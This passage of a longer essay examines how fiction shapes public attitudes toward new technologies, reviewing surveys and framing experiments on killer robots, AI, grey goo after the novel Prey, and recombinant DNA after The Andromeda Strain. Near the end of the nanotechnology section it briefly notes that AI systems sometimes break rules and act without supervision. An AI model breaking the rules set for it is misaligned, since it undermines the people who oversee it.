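Carpenter's survey also started an argument about what an opinion poll on an unfamiliar weapon measures. The pressure group Human Rights Watch had argued that killer robots might breach the Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Convention of 1899 that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Most of Carpenter's respondents opposed the weapons, which seemed to support this argument.

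Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asked a version of her question and gave some respondents context, such as that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Without context, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support rose with context. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on the circumstances, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

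Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that a pollster can get more or less any answer by asking leading questions. She argued that to learn what people think, one should ask in the plainest terms and let them explain their answers. She also objected that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour. She said that he would presumably have found the opposite had he described robots going haywire or slaughtering civilians, and that he would have objected if she had put such descriptions in her own question. Finally, she argued that conscience is what holds people back when something is useful, so telling respondents how useful the weapons are and seeing some give way doesn't measure it.

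Horowitz replied in a guest post on the same blog. He wrote that most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled opinion for a plain question to reveal. He said they would form one while politicians and campaigners argued, so it was worth finding out which arguments moved them. He added that a plain question has a frame too, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, and that people often find it hard to put moral attitudes into words. He denied claiming to measure the public conscience, and said he had left out conditions that made the weapons look worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them.

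Horowitz and Carpenter agree on more than their tone suggests. A plain question gives a fair picture of opinion at the time, but researchers need Horowitz's method of giving different people different versions to show how opinion would respond to an argument or a film. Carpenter is right, though, that the versions should include considerations on both sides, because comparing a Terminator reference only with reassuring information would make the reference look more powerful than it is.

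Horowitz's result also helps to explain why the term "killer robots" didn't change people's views. Calling an autonomous weapon a "killer robot" adds no information about the machine, while learning that it would save soldiers' lives gives people a reason to support it.

### What science-fiction viewers think

Watching a two-hour film in a laboratory is little exposure compared with a lifetime of watching films, so researchers who study lifetime viewing have to rely on what people say they watch.

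Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4 using questions about developing it, funding it publicly and banning it. Watching more science fiction was not associated with support for AI in March or with changes in support by the autumn.

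Brewer and colleagues did find associations when they looked at combinations of habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted autumn score was 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who ignored technology news, fans and non-viewers scored about the same. Fans who regularly discussed new technology with friends and family, however, had a predicted score of 1.77, against 2.65 for fans who never did.

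Brewer and colleagues' explanation is that other people influence how viewers interpret the films. News about AI in 2020 was more often hopeful than alarming, which may have led fans to remember the helpful machines and dismiss the murderous ones. Conversation may favour the murderous ones because they make better stories. This is plausible, and an experiment that paired frightening pictures with frightening descriptions of AI gave the researchers some reason to expect it. But the combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes, and the dramatic predicted scores are for people at the extremes of two habits at once.

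A survey in February 2024 came closer to measuring belief. It asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist, uploading human minds to a computer and terraforming (making other planets habitable). It asked whether they supported developing each one and how likely people were to develop it, from "very unlikely" (0) to "very likely" (3). The average likelihood rating for terraforming was 1.72, a little above the midpoint. Andrew Ng's joke relies on the idea of people living on Mars seeming obviously remote, and quite a few of these respondents might not have agreed that it is.

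People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading. Those who felt more absorbed while watching were more supportive of terraforming, and thought both technologies more likely to arrive. People more interested in science news were more supportive of both technologies and thought both more likely to arrive, and these links were generally stronger than those for viewing or absorption. People who rarely watched science fiction were assigned an absorption score of zero, so part of the apparent effect of absorption may be a difference between people who watch science fiction and people who don't.

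The likelihood question is about whether the technology will exist, not whether it will do harm, but a technology has to exist before it can hurt anyone. If a viewer's probability that powerful AI will arrive rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and she still thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, her probability of a catastrophe rises from 4 to 6 per cent. Excitement and fear could both grow this way, and surveys that measure only support would miss the change.

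### Who watches, and why

None of these surveys assigned people to watch science fiction or not, so the films may not have caused the attitudes. Suppose films have no effect, and 300 of 1,000 people love new technology. If 60 per cent of those 300 and 20 per cent of the other 700 choose to watch science fiction, the viewers will include 180 enthusiasts and 140 others. A survey would then find that 56 per cent of viewers love new technology, against 18 per cent of non-viewers. This self-selection would produce the same survey result as a powerful effect of the films.

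Attitudes can also influence what people watch. The 2024 survey cannot rule this out because it measured attitudes and viewing at the same time. Brewer and colleagues partly addressed the problem by comparing panel members who had similar attitudes in March and testing whether those who watched more science fiction had changed their attitudes more by the autumn. This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but not the possibility that some viewers were already growing keener on AI for other reasons and would have continued to do so.

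The direction of the link also varies by technology. Keen viewers were more hostile to autonomous weapons, about average on AI, and more favourable to mind uploading and terraforming. General enthusiasm for the future can't easily explain all of that. The pattern roughly fits the idea that particular stories influence viewers, since killer robots on screen are usually dangerous, while AI can be a threat like Skynet or a helper like the android Data in *Star Trek*. But the surveys used different questions in different years, so this explanation is a guess.

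### The reasons people give

Another approach is to ask people an open question and see whether films come up. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked their respondents for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, including 35 people (fewer than 2 per cent of the sample) who named the Terminator or Skynet. A separate 56 people talked about machines taking over or the end of the world. People who described AI as some kind of danger were noticeably less supportive of it, by about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-4 scale, but people who mentioned science fiction were not.

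Science fiction comes up even less when people explain why they reject warnings about AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it, and why. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by Lance Bush and David Moss, sorts the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some answers counted under more than one.

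| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

Nearly a quarter said that extinction would not happen, but only about ten people out of 342 brought up fiction. One of them wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". Jokes like Matthew Green's about AI safety researchers are evidently much more common among commentators than among ordinary people who share his doubts.

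The public's objections are closer to Andrew Ng's, but without his joke. Respondents said that climate change was more urgent, or that any danger was decades away, and about 8 per cent made both points. One respondent, who had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later, which is a version of the argument from failed warnings. Moss notes that many respondents thought they needn't worry about AI now because it isn't dangerous now, and didn't explain why there would be time later. Ng's short versions of the objection don't explain this either.

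Many people did object to the statement's own comparison of AI with nuclear war, which they found exaggerated or unfair. Moss suggests that such comparisons may provoke a backlash, but notes that someone can reject the comparison and still think AI is a serious danger. The survey had no group that read the statement without the comparison.

Moss also acknowledges that open answers are a weak guide to people's reasons, because people often don't know why they believe something and make up a reason when a researcher asks. Someone who grew up on films about robots and now finds AI extinction silly is unlikely to write that the films are why. The 2.9 per cent therefore measures how often people *offer* science fiction as a reason, and the films' real influence could be larger or smaller. The sample was also young, averaging about 34 years old, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match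 the country.

The authors of *From tools to thieves* got round some of this by not asking for reasons at all.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Myra Cheng, Angela Lee and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers. The most common were a tool (such as a calculator) and a brain, at about 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine at 9 per cent. Robots made up 8 per cent, and only some of those were the Terminator or similar. Most of the metaphors were friendly. During the study, people increasingly described AI as a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and their metaphors became warmer and more humanlike.

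People were asked how AI works, which is more likely to bring to mind everyday tools than disasters, so the low count of Terminators doesn't mean that few would think of one if asked about danger. It does suggest that the Terminator is not most people's basic idea of AI. All the answers also predate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which led newspapers to write about "Skynet Day". Cheng and colleagues checked which metaphors best predicted whether a person trusted AI and wanted to use it. "God" and "brain" went with more trust and "thief" with less, and "robot" was not among the strongest predictors.

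## Nanotechnology: grey goo, a bestselling novel and the survey experiments

Nanotechnology comes closer than AI to a natural test of how fiction affects judgments of risk. Nearly everyone who answers a survey question about AI has known about the Terminator for years, so nobody can find out what the same people would think if the film had never existed. But when a thriller about murderous nanorobots became a bestseller at the end of 2002, most people knew almost nothing about the real field. Scientists and officials feared that the book would turn the public against nanotechnology, and within about two years pollsters had surveyed people to find out.

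Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. The products on sale in the early 2000s were unexciting ones, such as sun lotion, tennis rackets and bandages containing tiny particles, but much of the public argument was about machines that nobody had built.

### From *Engines of Creation* to *Prey*

The machines come from K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers", molecular devices that would position reactive molecules precisely and so build almost anything, including more assemblers. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) recounts that Drexler expected them to bring manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and the colonisation of the solar system. But in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction",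 Drexler also wrote that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on ...".

The danger comes from repeated doubling. Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, after which both machines start copying again. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be 2³⁶ assemblers, or about 68 billion. Within a day they would weigh a ton, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth. The scenario depends on the assemblers never running short of material or energy. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them.

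"Grey goo" is the usual name for a mass of self-copying nanomachines that has escaped control and consumes everything to reproduce. Laurent and Petit (2005), in *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, explain that Drexler argued that assemblers were possible mainly by pointing to living cells, which are full of molecular machinery and copy themselves. They reply that cells are far more complex than any machine people have made or planned. They also cite the chemist George Whitesides's remark that a "green goo" takeover has already happened, since life transformed the soil, atmosphere and climate of a once mineral planet.

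In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". It was followed by *Prey*, a novel by Michael Crichton, who also wrote *Jurassic Park*. In *Prey*, a company with secret military funding loses control of a swarm of nanorobots, which starts hunting people. Crichton took his epigraph from Drexler and listed him twice in the bibliography. *Let Us Prey*, by the historian McCray, describes a launch planned for the Thanksgiving holiday, with network talk shows, a seven-city tour and an article by Crichton in a Sunday supplement with millions of readers. McCray's father, who had apparently borrowed the novel from his son's shelf, later summed up nanotechnology as tiny machines that scientists are trying to build and that "might take over".

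The timing alarmed people seeking research funding. The US government had launched a national nanotechnology programme in 2000, and its supporters were trying to have it written into law. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on nanomaterials. That April Prince Charles alluded to grey goo when he asked British scientists to consider the risks, and he later complained that the media had exaggerated his position. The British government responded by commissioning a report from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Even in 2005 and 2006, McCray recalls, people at meetings on nanotechnology and society regularly wondered what a film of *Prey*, which was never made, would do to public opinion.

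### Could the machines exist, and would talk of them do harm?

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was the best-known critic of assemblers. He made two objections, often together. Drexler quotes him as saying that people should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology. "Fuzzy-minded" is a claim about chemistry, that the machines cannot work, while the concern that the dream might scare people away is a claim about the public. Either could be true without the other, because people's fear of a machine need not depend on whether it can work.

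Baum introduces the December 2003 letters between Drexler and Smalley. On the chemistry, Smalley had earlier written that a machine building things atom by atom would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecules that do much of a cell's chemistry, manage without them. Smalley accepted this but objected that the enzymes we know work in water, and that nothing built that way could produce steel, silicon or most of what modern industry relies on. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes either. They would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together in the right orientation, and would keep apart molecules that might react in the wrong way.

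Smalley's last letter compared pressing molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love. He wrote that a robot arm would cause a reaction this way, but usually not the intended one, and that the list of products it could make reliably would be "very, very short". Drexler believed the list would be long. This was the main chemical disagreement, and only chemists could settle it. A commentary in the American journal The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler, and said that the two had talked past each other and that Smalley had ended with an emotional appeal.

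Smalley had spoken to about 700 schoolchildren and then read the best entries in an essay competition on why the writer was a "nanogeek". He reported that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most were deeply worried about them. He wrote that Drexler and his circle had "scared our children". This is some of the only evidence either man gave of how the story affected people's beliefs, and it is weak, because Smalley read about thirty essays by volunteers and had nothing to compare them with. The essays suggest that some young enthusiasts had taken the possibility seriously, but not that it put them off nanotechnology, since they were explaining why they were nanogeeks.

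Drexler also predicted that trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility would fail and expose researchers to a backlash. He said he had always used the dangers to argue for more research by the United States and its allies, and that many people had found this persuasive. Neither man mentioned a survey of public opinion.

By this time Drexler was moving away from grey goo. In the 2003 letters he wrote that his factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The following year he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that manufacturers would not need self-replicating machines, because machines that do one job without copying themselves would be much easier to build. A runaway replicator would therefore have to be built deliberately, and with difficulty. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Christine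 Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with him to prepare society for nanotechnology, likewise called deliberate abuse a much bigger problem than accidents in the institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004).

Drexler had abandoned the accident scenario, but he still held that the machines were feasible and dangerous in the wrong hands. A reader who had put the chance of molecular factories this century at 20 per cent, and the chance of grey goo given such factories at 10 per cent, would have put the overall chance of grey goo at 2 per cent. Drexler's new argument is a reason to lower the 10 per cent, perhaps to 1 per cent, but not to change the 20 per cent.

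The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in July 2004 that they had heard no evidence that self-replicating machines would be developed in the foreseeable future, and they directed attention to loose manufactured nanoparticles. They had also commissioned a poll that bore on Smalley's other claim, that talk of such machines would frighten the public.

### What people thought at the height of the publicity

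The pollsters interviewed 1,005 British adults in early 2004. According to Times Higher Education (2004), 29 per cent said they had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could give any definition, right or wrong. Of those who gave one, 68 per cent thought the technology would make things better in future. They numbered only about 190, so the margin of error is around 7 points, but they were presumably the people most likely to have read about grey goo. Nick Pidgeon, a member of the group preparing the report, said he found their optimism a little surprising given the coverage.

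Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 American adults by telephone the same year. About 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Even so, 40 per cent expected its benefits to exceed its risks, 38 per cent thought the two would be about equal, and 22 per cent expected more risk. Some 70 per cent felt at least somewhat hopeful, and only about 20 per cent were worried. The interviewers also asked which of five risks it was most important to avoid, and Foresight Institute lists the answers:

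| Most important risk to avoid | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Losing privacy to tiny surveillance devices | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles accumulating in the body | 19% |
| Economic disruption and lost jobs | 14% |
| Uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanobots | 12% |

Random choices would have given each risk about 20 per cent, so grey goo did worse than chance, two years after the most famous novel about it came out. One person in eight still chose it over every other risk on the list. But the question measured priorities, so we can't tell from the answers how likely people thought grey goo was. Someone who thought runaway nanobots would be the worst thing on the list, but impossible, had no reason to choose them.

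Flagg (2005), in *Nanotechnology and the Public*, reviewed 20 studies, including a 2004 survey of 706 Americans with a more direct question about the scenario. Sixteen per cent agreed that nanotechnology "may lead to the uncontrollable spread of very tiny self-replicating robots", compared with 60 per cent who agreed that it may lead to a loss of privacy. People can agree that something *may* happen without thinking it likely, so the proportion who thought it likely was probably lower than 16 per cent. In a 2001 internet survey of 3,909 volunteers by William Bainbridge, nine per cent agreed with the subtitle of Joy's essay, which says that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten to make humans an endangered species.

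Cobb and Macoubrie also found that eight per cent of their sample had read *Prey* or talked about it. Flagg reports that this did not significantly predict how people weighed risks against benefits, but McCray says of the same study that *Prey* made people expect more good from nanotechnology. Both accounts could be right if this group was somewhat more positive, but the difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for factors such as education and interest in science. The survey can't show that the novel changed anyone's views, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to read it.

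The null result does not rule out an effect. Only about 123 of the 1,536 respondents (8 per cent) had read *Prey*, so a comparison between them and everyone else has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. If the novel had persuaded 5 per cent of its readers that the risks were too great, the survey would probably have missed it. That hardly matters for the argument about public support, because a 5-point shift among 8 per cent of the population moves the national figure by less than half a point.

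The chemist and philosopher Joachim Schummer studied readers' attention rather than their opinions, by analysing which books Amazon customers bought together. He found that people who bought popular books about nanotechnology did not go on to buy nanotechnology fiction, or the other way round. He also found no direct link between *Prey* and any work of non-fiction. If the novel did lead readers to learn about the real technology, they did so in ways other than buying books.

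The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from surveys in the European Union. In 2001, before *Prey*, 29 per cent of those surveyed expected nanotechnology to improve life over the next 20 years, and 53 per cent didn't know. By 2005, after the novel, the Prince and the manifestos, about half expected an improvement, and the share who didn't know had fallen to 40 per cent. The questions were similar but not identical, and much else happened in those four years, including a lot of positive publicity. Perhaps optimism would have grown faster without grey goo, but the backlash that people feared does not appear in any of these surveys.

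Alpert, who worked at the Museum of Science in Boston, had suspected as much. In *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering* she calls the apocalyptic stories "simply a sideshow" and says that most Americans can watch Hollywood films without alarm. She cites interviews at a Chicago science museum, where very few visitors who knew of nanotechnology raised fears from science fiction, and some mentioned science fiction only to joke about groundless worries.

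### Experiments with specific and general frames

Cobb's *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (2005) describes an experiment within the same national telephone survey. Every respondent heard a definition of nanotechnology. Some then heard an extra passage about health risks, economic and environmental risks, various benefits, or the merits of science more generally.

Cobb found consistent but modest effects. Hearing about specific risks led more people to say that the risks would outweigh the benefits, and hearing about benefits had a slightly weaker opposite effect. Similarly, hope fell a little after a passage on health risks, and anger fell after one on health benefits. The largest changes Flagg reports in opinions about risk and benefit are around 10 per cent. Even respondents who had just heard about the risks did not, on the whole, conclude that the risks outweighed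 the benefits. Trust changed more. About half of respondents had little trust in business leaders to protect people from the risks, and that share rose to about three-quarters after a passage on dangers other than health.

One of Cobb's frames, a negative description that named no particular risk, did not change respondents' answers. Charli Carpenter similarly found no effect from the words "killer robots". "Grey goo" can also be a bare label, as when someone says it and rolls their eyes. But Drexler's chapter on exponential copying gives a reason to worry, whether or not that reason is a good one.

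Schütz and Wiedemann (2008), in *Framing effects on risk perception of nanotechnology*, did what hardly anyone else in this literature has done, and asked for probabilities. In March 2005 they gave 194 people in Innsbruck, mostly students and 79 per cent of them women, a short factual text on nanotechnology. One added passage described its benefits as medical, economic or environmental. Another said that it would make large multinational companies more powerful, or that it gave small and medium-sized firms a chance to compete. Participants then rated six scenarios from 0 per cent ("cannot happen") to 100 per cent ("will happen"). Three scenarios came from science fiction:

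- tiny robots get out of control and threaten the human race
- nanosystems integrate into living organisms and bring about humanity's end
- the technology produces dangerous hybrids of human and machine.

The colourful disasters received the lowest probabilities of the six scenarios, perhaps because the far-fetched ones stood out when all six were on the same page. Toxic nanoparticles and environmental damage came in the middle, and the vaguest item, that nanotechnology can lead to as yet unknown risks, came highest. Students in Tversky and Kahneman's study, by contrast, had judged a flood described in detail more likely than a flood in general. The comparison isn't exact, since "can lead to" is easier to accept than "will get out of control".

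The type of company made a significant difference to the probabilities people gave for five of the six scenarios, while the type of benefit made none for any of them. People who had read about multinationals gave higher probabilities, by between 10 and almost 30 percentage points in the three largest cases. The runaway robots were among the five (p = 0.042), although the sentence about companies contained no information on whether a robot can copy itself.

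That is a real shift in credence, but the evidence for it is limited. Schütz and Wiedemann ran a separate test for each of six scenarios, so one result could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. Under the usual strict correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, only the results for environmental damage and unknown risks remain significant. The design also lacked a group that read nothing about companies, so the study can't show whether reading about multinationals raised the estimates or reading about small firms lowered them.

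Schütz and Wiedemann think that people who know little about a technology judge it by something familiar, such as whether they trust whoever profits from it. The surveys fit this reasonably well, since the public had barely heard of nanotechnology but was hopeful about the science and suspicious of the businessmen.

### The same information, opposite directions

Pollsters had noticed that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it most, and some concluded that everyone would come to like it as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on about 1,850 American adults in December 2006. Roughly 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The risk paragraph covered nanomaterials that might harm people who breathed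 them in, damage to the environment, and invisible monitoring devices, but it did not mention out-of-control robots.

Everyone then answered one question about whether risks or benefits would be greater, scored here from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). The average was 2.66 without the information and 2.65 with it. From these averages alone, the information appears to have had no effect.

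But Kahan and colleagues had also measured their participants' values. "Individualists" want people left free to look after themselves, while "communitarians" put more weight on the needs of the group. "Hierarchs" are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and "egalitarians" dislike them. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about danger to what they already admire or resent, so someone who admires business finds it easier to believe that its products are safe.

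| Participants | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Of the last two groups, the egalitarian communitarians were slightly keener on nanotechnology without the information, by 0.08 points, but less keen with it, by 0.24 points. The two groups' shifts cancelled out in the overall average.

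The shifts are small: if answers on the four-point scale had a standard deviation of about 0.9, a shift of 0.16 is a *d* of less than 0.2. The 350 people were split into four groups averaging fewer than 90 each, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. The direction of the result therefore deserves more confidence than its size.

A novel like *Prey* could frighten readers who distrust corporations and amuse readers who like them. If these effects cancelled out, a survey that compared all readers with all non-readers would show no difference. The same problem applies to surveys of reactions to the Terminator. None of the nanotechnology surveys split the readers of *Prey* by their values, and with 123 readers the groups would have been small.

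Kahan and colleagues also explained why people who knew more about nanotechnology were more likely to approve of it. Among people who had read only the definition, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power, the internet and pornography, which reading about nanotechnology is unlikely to explain. More plausibly, a certain kind of person (more often male, educated and individualist) both reads about new technology and worries less about most things. That person may also be more likely to read techno-thrillers, which is another reason to doubt that *Prey* made its readers optimistic.

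Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report two further experiments. In one, people read arguments about nanotechnology from fictional experts and tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When experts with recognisable values appeared on both sides, participants' views moved closer together.

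The other experiment varied which use of nanotechnology was most prominent. Emphasizing consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and egalitarians more risk, while emphasizing pollution monitoring did the opposite. When the message presented nanotechnology as a remedy for something frightening, such as arsenic in groundwater or an attack with biological weapons, people judged nanotechnology itself to be riskier. Kahan and Rejeski suppose that anxiety about the threat spread to the remedy, but they hadn't predicted this result, so their explanation is a guess made after the fact. If it holds, a speaker who mentions the Terminator to say that real AI is nothing like it may also make AI seem riskier.

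In a 2011 paper, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested how much facts affect opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. They gave people arguments for or against each technology, some with a factual finding attached, and followed their opinions over time. Arguments with a finding changed opinions hardly more than those without one, and factual information mattered no more than background factors such as people's values. Once people had formed a clear view, they interpreted new facts in a way that favoured it.

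On that account, the order of events matters a good deal. If *Prey* or grey goo had introduced most people to nanotechnology and left them with a firm opinion, later reassurance from the Royal Society would have had little effect. But most people had formed no such opinion by 2004, so they received any later news with a vague goodwill towards science.

In a follow-up with nationally representative samples, Bolsen and Druckman's *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015) examined messages that politicise science, using carbon nanotubes again along with fracking for gas. Warning people about such messages in advance weakened their effect and made information about scientific consensus more persuasive. Audiences can sometimes be prepared, but politicisation differs from a frightening story, and the same preparation may not work for both.

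### Did grey goo hide the nanoparticles?

While Drexler and Smalley argued about whether molecular assemblers were possible, toxicologists were finding that carbon nanotubes damaged the lungs of rats and mice. The debate over assemblers, which did not exist, may have drawn attention away from the danger of nanotubes, which did.

Alpert describes "Hollywood-style nanophobia" as a smoke screen that hides more serious questions, including those about health, the environment, privacy and jobs. She is at least as worried about how officials respond to it. She warns that they may lump reasonable concerns in with the fantasies, dismiss them all, and decide that the public is not worth consulting. That would do harm even if grey goo never distracted the public at all.

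The timing, however, is evidence that grey goo was not a distraction. Laurent and Petit observe that writers often used grey goo to catch readers' attention before moving on to the toxicity of nanomaterials. The ETC Group did roughly this in its manifesto, mentioning grey goo as a long-term risk but demanding a moratorium on nanomaterials already in production, whose particles it compared to asbestos. Prince Charles's allusion to grey goo led to an official report that focused on nanoparticles. Several other bodies published reports in 2004, and papers on the toxic effects of nanoparticles multiplied. The public wasn't preoccupied with robots either, since more of Cobb and Macoubrie's respondents chose particles in the body (19 per cent) than runaway nanobots (12 per cent).

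Laurent and Petit's chronology doesn't prove that grey goo helped. Products were reaching the shops and the animal results were coming in, so toxicologists might have published just as much without Drexler. In 2005 the US government funded two university centres for nanotechnology in society, including McCray's own at Santa Barbara. McCray thinks *Prey* indirectly helped the national effort to study nanotechnology's implications for society, but says it would overstate the case to credit the novel with that effort.

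On balance the record counts against the distraction claim, at least where governments and campaigners are concerned. The attention went to the nanoparticles, and quickly. What remains open is the effect on an individual reader, since none of these experiments tested whether an article about grey goo changes how much people worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. (Critics make the same charge against warnings of extinction from AI, and there researchers have tested it.)

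### From nanotechnology to other technologies

The nanotechnology case is good evidence against the claim that a famous story about runaway technology is bound to turn the public against the real thing, since a single counterexample counts against a claim that strong. It also shows that experts can overestimate how easily others will panic, much as participants in Rebecca Collins's experiment expected colourful messages to sway everyone but themselves.

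The public's calm about nanotechnology in 2004 is weak evidence that fiction has little effect on opinions about AI. Only 8 per cent of Americans had read or discussed *Prey*, so national surveys would probably have shown calm even if stories like this usually affect opinion. Suppose calm was 95 per cent likely if such stories usually have little effect, and 80 per cent likely if they usually matter. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and someone who started at 50 per cent should move to about 54 per cent confidence that such stories usually have little effect.

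The audiences also differ. In 2004 hardly anyone could picture a nanometre-sized machine, and no incident in the news involved anything like one. People have pictured hostile robots for a century, and AI systems are now in ordinary use and do sometimes break rules. A film about AI can therefore draw on more familiar images, but viewers also have more real experience to weigh against it. The public's calm about grey goo is not evidence of how dangerous it was. As far as anyone can tell, people in 2004 were right to worry little about it, but most had never heard the arguments for or against it and would probably have been equally calm if Drexler's first version had been correct.

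The case against grey goo doesn't carry over to AI either. Drexler could drop the scenario because he found that manufacturers had no use for the dangerous feature, the ability to roam about and self-replicate. A factory can make its products with conveyors and fixed machines. But the ability to act without supervision is a large part of what customers pay for in AI agents.

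## Biotechnology: escaped microbes, Frankenfood and designer babies

Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), like his later novel *Prey*, is a thriller about something tiny that gets out of control. A lethal microbe arrives from space and begins to dissolve the seals of the secret underground laboratory where scientists are studying it. The novel sold about two million copies on its first release, and a film followed in 1971. Within a few years biologists had learned to combine genes from different species, and people arguing about whether this was safe kept bringing up Crichton's story.

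Genetic engineering later met the kind of public opposition that nanotechnologists feared, especially when it reached food. It is therefore the best case for the claim that a frightening fictional name can turn the public against a technology. But the historical record lets us only roughly separate the effect of the names from that of everything else happening at the time.

### *The Andromeda Strain* and Asilomar

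Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that a bacterium will copy a foreign gene. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him this might be dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he asked colleagues about it and then put the experiment on hold.

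In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would attach DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Scientists around the world complied.

The novel *The Andromeda Strain* was already part of the conversation, although it was not the source of either worry. Luis Campos, a historian of science, explains in the Science History Institute's *‘The Andromeda Strain’* (2025) that he found references to the novel throughout the letters and minutes of the period. In 1974 the journal *BioScience* printed an editorial headed "Andromeda Strain", which warned of "appalling dangers to the human race". Scientists considering laboratory safety also borrowed from the quarantine procedures for returning astronauts.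 Journalists were later blamed for linking genetics with germs from space, but they did not invent the link.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. They voted to resume the research under strict safeguards, with only four or five people voting against. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, adopted their conclusions as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Physical containment ranged from P1, roughly ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed high-security laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

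Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, lists eleven factors that participants or observers thought had mattered to the outcome. Fiction is one of them, but she gives it only one sentence, noting that people often claim the film heightened public fears. She writes more about the law professor Roger Dworkin, who explained on the last evening what might happen to scientists in court if their work hurt somebody. His talk scared them and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from doing it.

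Newspapers had paid little attention until then, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, they now "erupted with scare headlines". Berg complained that reporters had missed the point, because he supported the research and only wanted it done safely. Asked about an Andromeda strain, he said he could not think of a way to make one. He thought an organism that could do something wholly new, such as chew up plastic, was unlikely, and that the natural checks on living things would still apply.

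That is a good answer to Crichton's plot, but nobody at Asilomar was worried about plastic-eating microbes. Berg's own letter was about antibiotic resistance, toxins and tumour viruses, and the improbability of the film has no bearing on those risks. The comparison gave critics an exaggerated danger to talk about, which Berg could easily rebut.

### Whether the film changed a rule

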